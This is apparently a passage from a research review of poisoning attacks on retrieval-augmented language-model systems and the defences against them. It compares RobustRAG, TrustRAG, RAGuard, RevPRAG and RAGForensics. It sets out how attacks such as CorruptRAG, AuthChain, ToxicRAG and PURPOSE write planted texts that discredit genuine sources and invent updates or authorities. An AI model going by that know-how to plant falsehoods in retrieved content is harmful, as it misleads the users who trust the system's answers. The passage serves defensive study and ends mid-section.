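This worst case requires an attacker who can choose which documents to replace. An attacker who can only add texts, as in PoisonedRAG, pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine documents. If those are the three that gave no answer, three planted texts still leave Altman ahead by six to four. Xiang and colleagues account for this in their certificate. To check whether an answer withstands $k'$ added texts, they drop the $k'$ lowest-ranked documents, count the remaining votes, and require the leader to be ahead by more than $k'$. If it is, adding $k'$ texts cannot change the result, whatever they contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Testing a defence only against known attacks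 can't give this guarantee, because somebody may invent a better attack.

However, the certificate can be computed only in testing, because it requires the genuine documents and the correct answer, and the operator of a live system does not know which documents are genuine. A certified accuracy of 71 per cent means that the defence is guaranteed to answer 71 per cent of a benchmark's questions correctly under attack, but a user cannot tell from this figure whether a particular answer is one of those guaranteed to be correct.

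Free-text answers are harder to count because "Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" are different strings. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then receives the question and the remaining keywords, but not the retrieved texts. With ten documents and the default settings, RobustRAG keeps a keyword if it appears in at least a fifth of the non-abstaining answers. If six or more documents produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so a single planted text cannot add "Tim Cook" to the list. If five or fewer do, one answer is enough. To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues find the keywords that an attacker could keep or remove, run the model on every combination of them, and take the worst result.

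RobustRAG can also combine predictions while the model is writing, which suits longer answers. For each new token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when reading each document separately. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one planted text can cut the leading token's margin by at most 1. If the margin falls below a chosen threshold, RobustRAG uses the token that the model would write without any documents.

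Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 100 questions from each benchmark, with ten passages from Google Search per question, one of them malicious. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the certified accuracy, which holds for any text an attacker might write, was 71 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 38 per cent for short answers by the keyword method. On Natural Questions, the keyword method's certified accuracy was 26 per cent. Against actual PoisonedRAG texts, the keyword method cut the ASR from 80 to 15 per cent on RealtimeQA and from 37 to 12 per cent on Natural Questions. Its accuracy on RealtimeQA under that attack was 72 per cent, nearly twice the certified 38 per cent.

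The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on short questions. Without an attack, the system answered 71 per cent of the RealtimeQA questions correctly with the keyword method, compared with 69 per cent undefended. The largest loss was seven points, with the token method. Giving the model three documents at a time removed that loss but weakened the guarantee. Quality fell more on longer texts. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, the keyword method lowered the score a judging model gave them from 78 to 65 out of 100. Answering took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long, rather than ten times, because each of the ten separate readings is short. Xiang and colleagues left out questions such as HotpotQA's, whose answers depend on several documents, and a method that reads each document alone is poorly suited to them.

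### Filtering texts before the model reads them

A filter removes suspect texts and lets the model read the rest together. The simplest kind removes texts with high perplexity, which Zou and colleagues had tried with a questionable measurement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the test with an actual language model, Llama-2-7B. They flagged any text with a higher perplexity than 90 per cent of a random sample from the knowledge base. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, this flagged every white-box text, but also 80 and 72 per cent of the genuine ones. On Natural Questions, it flagged none of the white-box texts. The jumbled openings are therefore detectable in some knowledge bases, but the filter also flags too many genuine texts.

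*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a filter that relies on planted texts resembling one another. If an attacker has a language model write five passages supporting the same wrong answer to the same question, the passages will be similar, whereas genuine documents on a subject usually differ more. TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts with K-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together, and looks for texts that are suspiciously similar in both embeddings and wording. Later stages add the model's own knowledge, resolve conflicts, and have the model assess the information before it answers.

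TrustRAG was also tested with individual stages switched off. At the highest poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 39 to 56 per cent of questions without clustering, depending on the benchmark, but on only 2 to 5 per cent with clustering and no self-assessment. When only one text in five was planted, the attack succeeded on 19 to 32 per cent of questions with clustering and no self-assessment. A single planted text has no near-copy, so clustering is of little use against it and the defence depends on the later stages. Voting, by contrast, copes with one planted text but fails against five.

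Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tested TrustRAG with no attack under way. It discarded 21 per cent of the genuine texts retrieved on Natural Questions, 33 per cent on HotpotQA and 47 per cent on MS MARCO. The system then answered 74, 87 and 91 per cent of the questions correctly, respectively. Genuine texts about the same fact can also resemble one another, especially on the web, where sites copy each other. This may explain why TrustRAG discarded so many on MS MARCO. The stages after clustering also make the language model do extra work on every question.

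Cheng and colleagues propose their own filter, RAGuard, which they published in October 2025. It begins by retrieving three times as many texts as usual, 15 instead of five, so that five planted texts make up at most a third of the candidates. It then splits each text $R$ into two parts and uses GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each, on a logarithmic scale:

$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid r_{0:i-1})$$

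A white-box PoisonedRAG text has a jumbled opening and a fluent remainder, so $f$ should differ sharply between the two parts even if its average over the whole text looks normal. RAGuard removes a text if this difference is unusually large in either direction, if either part has an unusually high $f$, or if the text is unusually similar to the question. The cut-offs are the 2.5 per cent extremes among 1,000 texts drawn at random from the knowledge base. The model then reads up to five of the remaining texts.

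Cheng and colleagues report strong results for RAGuard. It missed 3.8 per cent of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions, 5.9 per cent on HotpotQA and 7.6 per cent on MS MARCO. It also wrongly removed between 2.8 and 9.9 per cent of genuine texts. Without an attack, it answered at least 99.8 per cent of questions correctly on each benchmark. They report only a slight increase in running time, which is plausible because GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

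Several of these figures are hard to accept. The questions come from PoisonedRAG, and the undefended system of Zou and colleagues got far more of them wrong, although it ran on a different model. The error rates also conflict. RAGuard removes a text that fails any of its three tests, so with the same thresholds it must remove at least as many genuine texts as a version with only two of the tests. But on Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues report that the full filter removed 2.8 per cent of genuine texts, while the version without the test for a high $f$ removed 40 per cent. The similarity test as written would also remove nearly every retrieved text, true or false, because the 15 best matches among 2.7 million texts will almost all be closer to the question than 97.5 per cent of a random sample.

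Cheng and colleagues also offer a theorem, which assumes that the model answers correctly whenever most of the texts it reads are genuine. Let $\rho$ be the share of planted texts in the knowledge base and $\beta$ the chance that such a text passes the filters. If $\rho\beta < \tfrac12$, they state, the accuracy with $k$ texts is at least

$$1 - e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-\rho\beta\right)^2\rho\beta$$

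As printed, this bound guarantees very little, since the constant $c$ never exceeds 0.0062 and the bound with five texts is therefore at most about 3 per cent. The formula seems to contain an algebra slip, because it multiplies by $\rho\beta$ where the derivation calls for dividing. Correcting it would still leave a deeper problem. The proof assumes that the share of poison among retrieved texts is no higher than in the knowledge base as a whole, but PoisonedRAG plants 500 texts among millions and still fills almost every place in the top five.

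### Reading the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) examines the model as it processes the retrieved texts and leaves the texts themselves alone. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. RevPRAG records every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. If they resemble those recorded during known attacks, it flags the answer.

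To build the detector, Tan and colleagues attacked RAG systems themselves and saved activations from two kinds of case: correct answers based on accurate texts, and target answers based on planted ones. They then trained a neural network to turn each set of activations into a point, so that cases of the same kind lie close together. Training uses three cases at a time: an anchor $x_a$, a case $x_p$ of the same kind, and a case $x_n$ of the other kind. The network learns to reduce

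$$L = \max\big(d(x_a,x_p) - d(x_a,x_n) + m,\; 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points. The loss reaches zero once the case of the other kind is farther from the anchor than the case of the same kind by at least the margin $m$. To judge a new answer, RevPRAG finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

RevPRAG caught 97 to 99.9 per cent of poisoned answers across three benchmarks and five open models, the largest being Llama2-13B. It wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7 per cent of correct answers. On HotpotQA, it caught 96 to 99.5 per cent whether one or all five of the retrieved texts were planted, so it does not need most of the texts to be genuine. A check on Llama3-8B took about 0.002 seconds. RevPRAG doesn't change the system's answers, so the only harm it does on clean questions is to raise false alarms. These could be a burden even at a rate of 1 per cent, because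 operators would see about ten false alarms for every attack caught if one question in a thousand retrieved a planted text.

The training cases make the result less general than it seems. They include neither ordinary mistakes made from genuine documents nor correct answers given despite a planted text. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise PoisonedRAG's writing style in the prompt rather than anything about how a model adopts a falsehood. A comparison by Tan and colleagues partly supports this suspicion. On HotpotQA, a classifier that judged only the retrieved texts caught 95.6 per cent of attacks with 1.8 per cent false alarms, while RevPRAG caught 97.3 per cent with 1.7 per cent.

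RevPRAG also requires access to the model's activations, which a company renting a model from OpenAI or Google does not have. The provider could run the check for its customers, as Tan and colleagues suggest. The provider would still need labelled examples of each new attack, and flagging a poisoned answer does not give the user a correct one.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

RAGForensics, which Zhang and colleagues presented in April 2025, looks for the texts behind a wrong answer after an attack has succeeded. It starts when a user reports the answer through a feedback button. If the user reports that the RAG system named Tim Cook as head of OpenAI, RAGForensics retrieves the top five texts for that question again. A language model judges whether each one pushes a reader towards the answer "Tim Cook". RAGForensics removes the texts that do, retrieves five more from what remains,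 and repeats the process until it has found five harmless ones.

RAGForensics instructs the judging model to ignore whether the answer is true. The model only has to match a text to a given answer, which doesn't require knowledge of who runs OpenAI. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted texts across three attacks and three benchmarks, and wrongly removed at most 2.7 per cent of the genuine texts it examined. Its accuracy held when Zhang and colleagues planted as many as 40 texts per question, because the search continues until it finds no more of them. It also held when they added misleading statements or the correct answer to the planted texts.

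Removing poisoned texts does not supply the correct answers. After the removals, the ASR was zero on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and between 6 and 12 per cent on HotpotQA. But the system correctly answered only 52 to 56 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions and 40 to 54 per cent of those from HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to between 96 and 100 per cent by adding a text with the correct answer and instructing the model to prefer it. Somebody has to find that answer first, so the improvement shows only that the system can repeat a correction it is given.

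Ordinary questions need no extra computation. A reported question with five planted texts takes about ten calls to the judging model, and one with 40 takes about 45. The greater harm is to everyone who believed the wrong answer before somebody reported it, and users may never report a plausible falsehood.

The method also depends on honest reports. If an attacker falsely reported "Sam Altman" as a wrong answer, the judging model, which is told to disregard the truth, would flag the genuine documents that name Altman, and RAGForensics would delete them. An operator could prevent this by having a person check the reported answer before any deletion, but that would add work. Zhang and colleagues do consider wrong answers that nobody planted. They ask the question again after the deletions and conclude that there was no attack if the answer stays the same. In the Altman case, the answer might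 well change because the documents supporting it had been deleted.

### When planted texts fill the top five

Voting cannot work in PoisonedRAG's setup, where the model usually read almost no genuine text. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the useful genuine texts must outnumber the malicious ones, and their certified accuracy fell to zero when five of ten passages were malicious. They had web search in mind, where it is reasonable to assume one malicious passage in ten because an attacker would struggle to capture most of Google's top results. That assumption is less reasonable for a company store that accepts documents from outsiders.

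Later papers tested these defences against PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly under the white-box attack.

| Defence | Who ran the test | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Zhang and colleagues | 52 | 14 | 62 |
| RobustRAG | Cheng and colleagues | 63 | 53 | 57 |
| TrustRAG | Cheng and colleagues | 56 | 77 | 75 |
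| RAGuard | Cheng and colleagues | 99.9 | 99 | 97 |

Zhang and colleagues included only questions on which the attack had already succeeded, 50 per benchmark, and used GPT-4o-mini, whereas Cheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5. These differences may account for some of the gap between 14 and 53 per cent on HotpotQA, but the gap is so wide that both figures are poor guides to RobustRAG's strength. Both groups were also testing RobustRAG as a competitor to their own systems, and the two papers share two authors.

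RobustRAG's correct answers in this test probably come from what the model learned in training, since planted texts should have won nearly every vote. In its last step, RobustRAG gives the model a list of keywords without the persuasive passages around them, and a model that has already learned the answer may then give it despite a false name in the list. If so, the defence would do worse on a company's private facts, which no model has learned in training.

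Retrieving more texts does not make voting reliable either. To outnumber five planted texts, a system needs at least six genuine ones that contain the answer, and Cheng and colleagues found that most questions had no more than five relevant genuine texts in the knowledge base. The same shortage affected RAGuard, whose accuracy began to fall when there were more than seven planted texts per question, although it still recognised them about as well as before. Cheng and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to plant that many, but PoisonedRAG's texts are easy to write.

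TrustRAG's clustering, RevPRAG and RAGForensics can all work even when genuine passages are not the majority of those retrieved. However, TrustRAG's clustering needs the planted texts to resemble each other, RevPRAG needs a familiar pattern in the model's activations, and RAGForensics needs a user's report that identifies the false answer. PoisonedRAG produces plenty of both the resemblance and the pattern, because it plants five passages with the same structure for every question. A single ordinary-looking planted text would produce much less of either, but it would also leave the genuine majority that voting defences need.

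## Attacks that need one document or survive a consistency check, 2025 to 2026

An attacker who plants only one text must get the model to answer from it rather than from the genuine texts retrieved with it. A single PoisonedRAG text among four genuine ones succeeded only about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, posted April 2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that succeeded 84 to 98 per cent of the time with one planted text per question. The planted text includes a reason to disregard the texts that contradict it.

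A planted text also has fewer competitors because many of the retrieved texts don't support the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge how many of the five texts retrieved without an attack supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did.

### Discrediting the genuine texts

A CorruptRAG text opens with the target question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. It then claims that many sources give the correct answer but are out of date, and that newer data support the attacker's target answer. The attacker therefore must know the correct answer, which is easy for public facts, but needs no access to the retriever or the model.

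In the OpenAI example, articles naming Sam Altman would normally count against a text naming Tim Cook. But the planted text describes such articles as old and mistaken, so the three in the prompt would be expected even if the planted text were true, and a fourth would do little to discredit it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to language models' tendency to trust recent information, but their tests suggest that recency is only part of the explanation. When they removed the words marking one answer as old or the other as new, one word at a time, the ASR on Natural Questions fell from 97 per cent to no lower than 91. The model may be responding mainly to the explicit statement that one answer is wrong and the other right.

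The attack has two versions. One fills in a fixed template, and the other has GPT-4o-mini rewrite the result as about 30 words of fluent text, so that the falsehood can also affect related questions. The two versions worked about equally well on the target questions. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 100 questions from each of the three benchmarks that Zou and colleagues used, with four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o-mini judged that the reply contained the target answer. Under the same conditions, a single black-box PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 52 to 83 per cent of questions.

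They also tested whether more genuine texts would outweigh the planted one. For each question, they added five texts supporting the correct answer and had the system retrieve ten texts instead of five. The table shows the ASR before and after, in per cent, with GPT-4o-mini answering.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69 → 14 | 83 → 1 | 69 → 17 |
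| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 97 → 80 | 98 → 74 | 92 → 72 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95 → 81 | 97 → 74 | 96 → 77 |

The extra texts almost stopped PoisonedRAG, but CorruptRAG still succeeded on about three in four questions. An operator could not use this defence in practice because it requires knowing the target questions and their correct answers in advance.

The other defences were even less effective. Rewording the question left an ASR of 90 to 96 per cent on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 74 to 79 per cent on MS MARCO. A detector that looked for instructions in the retrieved texts cut the ASR of ordinary prompt injection to 5 or 6 per cent, but left CorruptRAG, whose texts contain no commands, with an ASR of 92 to 98 per cent.

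Zhang and colleagues did not test RobustRAG, the voting defence. It should work better against this attack because the model never reads the planted text alongside the articles it discredits. But if only one retrieved article contains the correct answer, the vote is tied.

### Putting all the evidence in one text

Some questions require several facts. To answer "Who runs the company that made ChatGPT?", a system has to find out who made ChatGPT and then who runs OpenAI. The genuine texts may each supply one of these facts, but an attacker can write a single text that links ChatGPT to OpenAI and names the wrong person as its head.

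In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called AuthChain for such questions. A language model first extracts what the user wants to know, the people and things the question names, and the relations between them. The attack then generates a passage that gives the target answer. Another model call checks whether the passage covers every element of the question and, if not, returns it for revision. Revision took 1.3 rounds on average. The attacker then adds a claim that a suitable institution has recently confirmed the answer.

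AuthChain gets its planted text retrieved by covering every element of the question, without needing to copy the question itself. The retriever returned the text for 98 per cent of questions on HotpotQA, 94 per cent on Natural Questions and 91 per cent on MS MARCO. With one planted text per question, the ASR was between 74 and 90 per cent across six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Chang and colleagues counted any reply containing the target answer as a success. A single PoisonedRAG text had an ASR of 25 to 69 per cent on the same models.

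One of their experiments isolates the effect of the appeal to authority. They selected 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, and made false documents by changing the answer in genuine ones. When three quarters of the documents in the prompt were genuine, GPT-4o gave the false answer to 2.5 per cent of the questions. This rose to 46 per cent when AuthChain added invented institutional backing and recent dates to the false documents, even though most of the documents were still genuine.

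Chang and colleagues also tested AuthChain against two defences. InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved texts support an answer before giving it, and AuthChain's ASR under this defence was 25 to 60 per cent. AstuteRAG has the model write out relevant information from its training and reconcile it with the texts, and the ASR was 11 to 52 per cent. Both defences helped, but they worked better against PoisonedRAG, whose ASR under AstuteRAG was at most 33 per cent.

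Rewording the questions barely affected AuthChain, but three rounds of related discussion beforehand weakened it. Its attack success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 90 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA, and from 74 per cent on both other benchmarks to 54 and 57 per cent. Chang and colleagues suspect that the conversation supplied evidence for the correct answer.

### Inventing a history

The planted text in CorruptRAG says the old answer is obsolete but doesn't explain why. In *ToxicRAG* (September 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues add an explanation. Their planted text acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree on the new answer. The attacker tests this text by showing it alone to a language model, and has the text revised up to twice if the model doesn't give the new answer.

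Lu and colleagues planted one text per question and tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ASR was 86 to 91 per cent on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 on MS MARCO. They counted an attack as successful when a judging model found that the reply adopted the target answer and that the system had not given that answer before the attack. They did not test any defences.

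These figures are weak evidence about a knowledge base of normal size. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and planted 100 false ones among them. Nearly half of the texts retrieved for a typical question were planted, many presumably for other questions. The MS MARCO test is more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages. The system retrieved a planted text for only 66 per cent of questions in that test, so an ASR above 60 per cent means the attack nearly always worked once its text reached the model.

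In these tests, ToxicRAG matched every earlier attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points. But Lu and colleagues report two results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions that differ by 17 points, more than any of these leads, under what appear to be the same settings. The result was 88 per cent in the main test and 71 per cent in a comparison of retrievers.

The comparison with CorruptRAG is more informative because the differences are larger. CorruptRAG's fixed template succeeded on only 28 to 58 per cent of questions with these small models, and its rewritten version on 55 to 77 per cent. A blunt statement that other sources are outdated may therefore need a more capable model to have its full effect, though the judging rules and knowledge bases also differed from Zhang and colleagues'.

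### Passing a consistency check

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, posted in August 2026, aimed their attack at systems that look for contradictions before answering. They tested three such systems:

- AstuteRAG merges the model's own knowledge with the retrieved texts over several rounds.
- FaithfulRAG uses the model's knowledge to check individual facts in the retrieved texts.
- MADAM-RAG assigns each text to a separate agent and has the agents debate.

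A text that simply names Tim Cook as head of OpenAI contradicts both the genuine articles and the model's knowledge, so these systems have a good chance of catching it. Wang and colleagues avoid the contradiction by keeping the true facts and inventing a later event, such as a recent handover from Altman to Cook. Older articles cannot rule this out because they predate the supposed handover.

The attacker cannot see what the target system knows, so he asks a publicly available language model for facts about the question and uses them as a substitute. Let $\mathcal{F}_q$ be this set of facts, $e$ the invented event, $y^\star$ the correct answer and $\tilde{y}$ the target answer. Wang and colleagues want an event that satisfies

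$$\mathcal{F}_q \cup \{e\} \not\models \bot, \qquad \mathcal{F}_q \cup \{e\} \models \tilde{y}, \qquad e \models \neg y^\star$$

where $\models$ means "implies" and $\bot$ is a contradiction. In words, the event is consistent with the known facts, together they imply the target answer, and the event alone rules out the correct one.

These conditions cannot all be literally true if the known facts include the correct answer, because the event would contradict it. They become compatible once each fact has a date. For example, Altman could have led OpenAI last year and Cook could lead it today. Encyclopaedias and news articles often state such facts in the present tense without a date, so a model can interpret them as descriptions of the past.

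Wang and colleagues planted one text for each of PoisonedRAG's 300 questions and tested five recent models. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the replies. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of replies that adopt the target answer or treat both answers as plausible. The table gives the ASR range across the three benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | No check | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
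| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76–98 | 51–72 | 70–91 | 53–78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76–93 | 69–77 | 76–92 | 35–57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71–93 | 16–32 | 70–89 | 13–28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59–84 | 8–23 | 63–87 | 9–21 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 44–72 | 10–26 | 68–81 | 12–26 |

PURPOSE had a higher ASR than PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and an attack called PARADOX in 35 of the 45 combinations of model, benchmark and check. Its average lead over the strongest of these was 9.7 points. However, each attack selected its own target answers, and PURPOSE selects ones that fit the known facts. Some of its lead may therefore come from easier targets, and an attacker who needs one particular false answer might get a lower ASR.

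FaithfulRAG offered almost no protection. With Qwen3.5-Plus, it raised the ASR on every benchmark, perhaps because it is designed to keep answers faithful to the retrieved texts. MADAM-RAG appears to offer much better protection with GPT-5.2, but it answered only 34 to 41 per cent of questions correctly even without an attack, compared with 77 to 88 per cent when GPT-5.2 read the texts without a debate.

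Defenders did best with AstuteRAG running on GPT-5.2. It answered 78 to 94 per cent of questions correctly without an attack, and PURPOSE succeeded on only 8 to 23 per cent. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG, an older and cruder attack, succeeded on 15 to 49 per cent. PURPOSE did better than CorruptRAG against AstuteRAG with each of the other three models that Wang and colleagues tested for this comparison. Avoiding contradiction therefore helps an attack against some models, but it did not help against GPT-5.2. Using a newer model without a check did not protect the system, since CorruptRAG succeeded on about 90 per cent of questions when GPT-5.2 simply read the retrieved texts.

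### Which part of the story persuades the model

Wang and colleagues rebuilt their attack one component at a time and tested it on Natural Questions, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the answering model. Against AstuteRAG, a text that only asserted the target answer had an attack success rate (ASR) of 19 per cent. Adding an invented event raised the ASR to 34 per cent. Making the event fit the known facts, which is the central idea of the attack, left it at 34 per cent. Rewriting the text to match the question closely and citing unnamed authorities raised it to 54 per cent, and naming the authorities raised it to 61 per cent.

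Fitting the event to the known facts raised the ASR from 52 to 64 per cent against MADAM-RAG, but by only three points against FaithfulRAG. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for including an explanatory event than for making it consistent with known facts. A separate measurement confirms that PURPOSE's texts contradict those facts less than other attacks' texts do, but not that this is why they succeed.

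The evidence on authority is also mixed. Wang and colleagues found that naming the authorities added at most eight points, and Lu and colleagues found little difference between 5 and 25 invented institutions. Chang and colleagues measured a far larger effect, but they compared texts with an endorsement to texts without one. A model may need some apparent source before it accepts a surprising claim, with extra names adding little.

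The invented event can concern a fact that does not normally change. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the answer could change over time, could be revised by new evidence, or was fixed. Averaged over the five models, AstuteRAG systems gave the target answer to 34 per cent of the changeable questions in Natural Questions and 40 per cent of the fixed ones. The groups contained only 18 and 43 questions, so the difference means little, and on the other two benchmarks fixed facts were harder to attack. Still, the systems often gave the target answer for fixed facts, even though a claimed change to such a fact should itself raise suspicion.

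### Telling a false update from a real one

Suppose OpenAI replaces Altman with Cook, and the first report of it enters a knowledge base full of older articles. If an attacker planted an identical report when no such change had happened, the model would receive the same texts and have the same training. Apart from random variation, it would give the same answer in both cases, so it could not reject the false report without also rejecting the true one.

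CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and PURPOSE exploit this problem, and AuthChain does so partly by using recent dates. A system that always relied on its training or the majority of texts would resist these attacks better, but it would be slow to report real changes. Operators use RAG largely to keep answers up to date. Wang and colleagues measured AstuteRAG's attack-free accuracy only on old benchmark questions, where the model's existing knowledge is usually right. Its accuracy on real news or a company's private facts could be considerably lower.

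A system needs outside information to tell the two reports apart. Wang and colleagues recommend that systems trace where a claimed update came from, verify its date and confirm that the change took place. Chang and colleagues propose checking new documents against trusted sources before adding them, searching the wider web for recent claims, and watching for clusters of documents that use similar appeals to authority. They also advise judging the evidence and its provenance separately from the authority a text cites. An attacker can write any institution's name into a document, so a system would have to check with the institution or a page the institution controls.

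Neither group tested these proposals. Searching the web would probably expose a fictitious change of leadership at OpenAI, because newspapers would have covered a real one. It would help less with an obscure fact, where the attacker's page might be the only recent source. A system could also wait for a second independent report before accepting a change, but it would then keep giving the old answer for longer after a real change.

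### Spreading the claim over several texts

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (September 2026) return to planting five texts per question, but only about a fifth of each 120-word text favours the false answer, and the rest is ordinary background. The texts support the answer in different and mostly indirect ways, so a person or filter examining them one at a time has little reason to reject any of them.

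Pereira and colleagues tested 108 configurations, using 100 questions from each of HotpotQA and MS MARCO, three kinds of retriever and two models, Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They retrieved two, three or five texts per question, and used either one knowledge base or two copies, with one or both poisoned. Retrieving more texts made the attack more effective because more weak hints reached the model together. Poisoning both knowledge bases also helped the attacker, while a clean second copy and stronger retrievers reduced the effect.

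Retrieving more texts weakens PoisonedRAG but can strengthen this attack, because going from two texts to five may complete the set. Beyond five, genuine texts would presumably begin to dilute the hints, but Pereira and colleagues did not test larger numbers.

Their evidence that the texts are hard to detect is weaker, because they scored each text's visibility with their own measure, which gives most weight to direct statements of the false answer. An attack built to avoid such statements is bound to score well. A defence that compares all the retrieved texts might still detect that several point towards the same unsupported answer.

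### Attacking without knowing the question

All the attacks so far require the attacker to know roughly what the user will ask. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026, first posted in December 2025) removes this requirement. The attacker starts from a genuine document, such as a medical guideline, and chooses a fact in it to falsify. The attacker has no access to the target system and plants a single document.

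MIRAGE uses a language model to describe different kinds of readers and write the questions each might ask about the document. It works the subjects of these questions into the text so that many possible questions will retrieve it. It then revises the document repeatedly, using a substitute retriever and language model to estimate whether each version would be retrieved and believed. Unlike the gibberish passages of Zhong and colleagues, the document can be written without the retriever's parameters or a set of real questions.

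Chen and colleagues tested MIRAGE on real questions from each dataset, not on the invented ones. They argue that the short factual questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA are a poor guide to working systems, so they chose BioASQ, FinQA and TiEBe, whose documents are longer and more specialised. They report that MIRAGE was more effective and harder to detect than earlier attacks across three retrievers and three language models.

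## Outside the test setup: long documents, newer models and real cases

Researchers tested most of these attacks on knowledge bases of short passages, each stored whole, with few correct texts for each question. Working systems often differ in both respects. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, posted in May 2025, measures how much the number of correct texts matters. It compares 13 attacks and 7 defences on five sets of questions: the three that Zou and colleagues used, plus SQuAD and BoolQ. For each set, it also tests a medium and a large expansion of the knowledge base, made by adding texts that contain the correct answers, for a total of 15 datasets.

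### More true texts on each question

GPT-4o-mini answered each question from the five best-matching texts and also judged whether a reply gave the target answer. The reported retrieval scores are possible only if the researchers planted five texts per question, even for CorruptRAG, which was designed to need only one. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for the original knowledge base and its medium and large expansions.

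| Questions | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62 → 11 → 3 | 88 → 50 → 20 |
| HotpotQA | 81 → 20 → 5 | 99 → 47 → 12 |
| MS MARCO | 81 → 30 → 8 | 96 → 66 → 44 |
| BoolQ | 65 → 35 → 11 | 91 → 48 → 18 |
| SQuAD | 91 → 21 → 4 | 96 → 65 → 33 |

PoisonedRAG's starting success rate on Natural Questions was well below the original 97 per cent. The researchers attributed this to the answering model, which they had to replace because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. But Zou and colleagues had found that the attack worked just as well on GPT-4, so the different target questions and method of counting successes may also have contributed.

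The added texts weakened the attack partly by displacing planted ones. On Natural Questions, the average number of PoisonedRAG texts among the five retrieved fell from 4.8 to 2.4 in the medium expansion and to about one in the large. But displacement cannot be the whole explanation, because when Zou and colleagues put two planted texts beside three genuine ones, the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent here. Their genuine texts often lacked the answer, whereas the added texts contain it and so directly contradict the false one.

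Retrieving more texts helps only if the extra ones contain the correct answer. On the original Natural Questions, most attacks worked about equally well however many texts the system retrieved, because there were few correct ones left to find. Falsifying a company's refund policy, which may appear in a single internal document, is closer to this original test. The name of OpenAI's chief executive appears on many web pages, so an attacker trying to falsify it faces something like the large expansion.

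### How the defences ranked

On the original Natural Questions, TrustRAG did far better than the other defences.

| Defence | ASR of PoisonedRAG (%) | ASR of CorruptRAG, rewritten (%) | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 88 | 27 |
| Filter for high perplexity | 60 | 89 | 27 |
| Filter for vector length | 61 | 89 | 27 |
| Rewording the question | 62 | 83 | 25 |
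| AstuteRAG | 58 | 69 | 39 |
| InstructRAG | 57 | 62 | 39 |
| RobustRAG | 31 | 26 | 43 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 4 | 68 |

TrustRAG's clustering works best, and RobustRAG's vote worst, when an attacker plants five texts per question, so the defenses might rank differently against a single planted text.

TrustRAG also reduced accuracy when no poison reached the model, which the table does not show. This happened in the test of Phantom, one of the 13 attacks, which failed completely because the retriever never returned its texts. The undefended system answered 99 per cent of those questions correctly, but only 82 per cent with TrustRAG.

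### A planted text cut in two

When a RAG system splits a long document into passages, or chunks, it may split a text planted there. In *Confundo*, posted in February 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks are designed for a knowledge base that stores the planted text in one piece. Tests on very short documents don't reveal this problem because the system doesn't need to split them.

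Suppose an attacker adds a passage to a long web page about technology companies. As in PoisonedRAG, the passage opens with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and continues with a false report that Tim Cook has taken over. The system splits the page every 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and one split falls just after the question mark.

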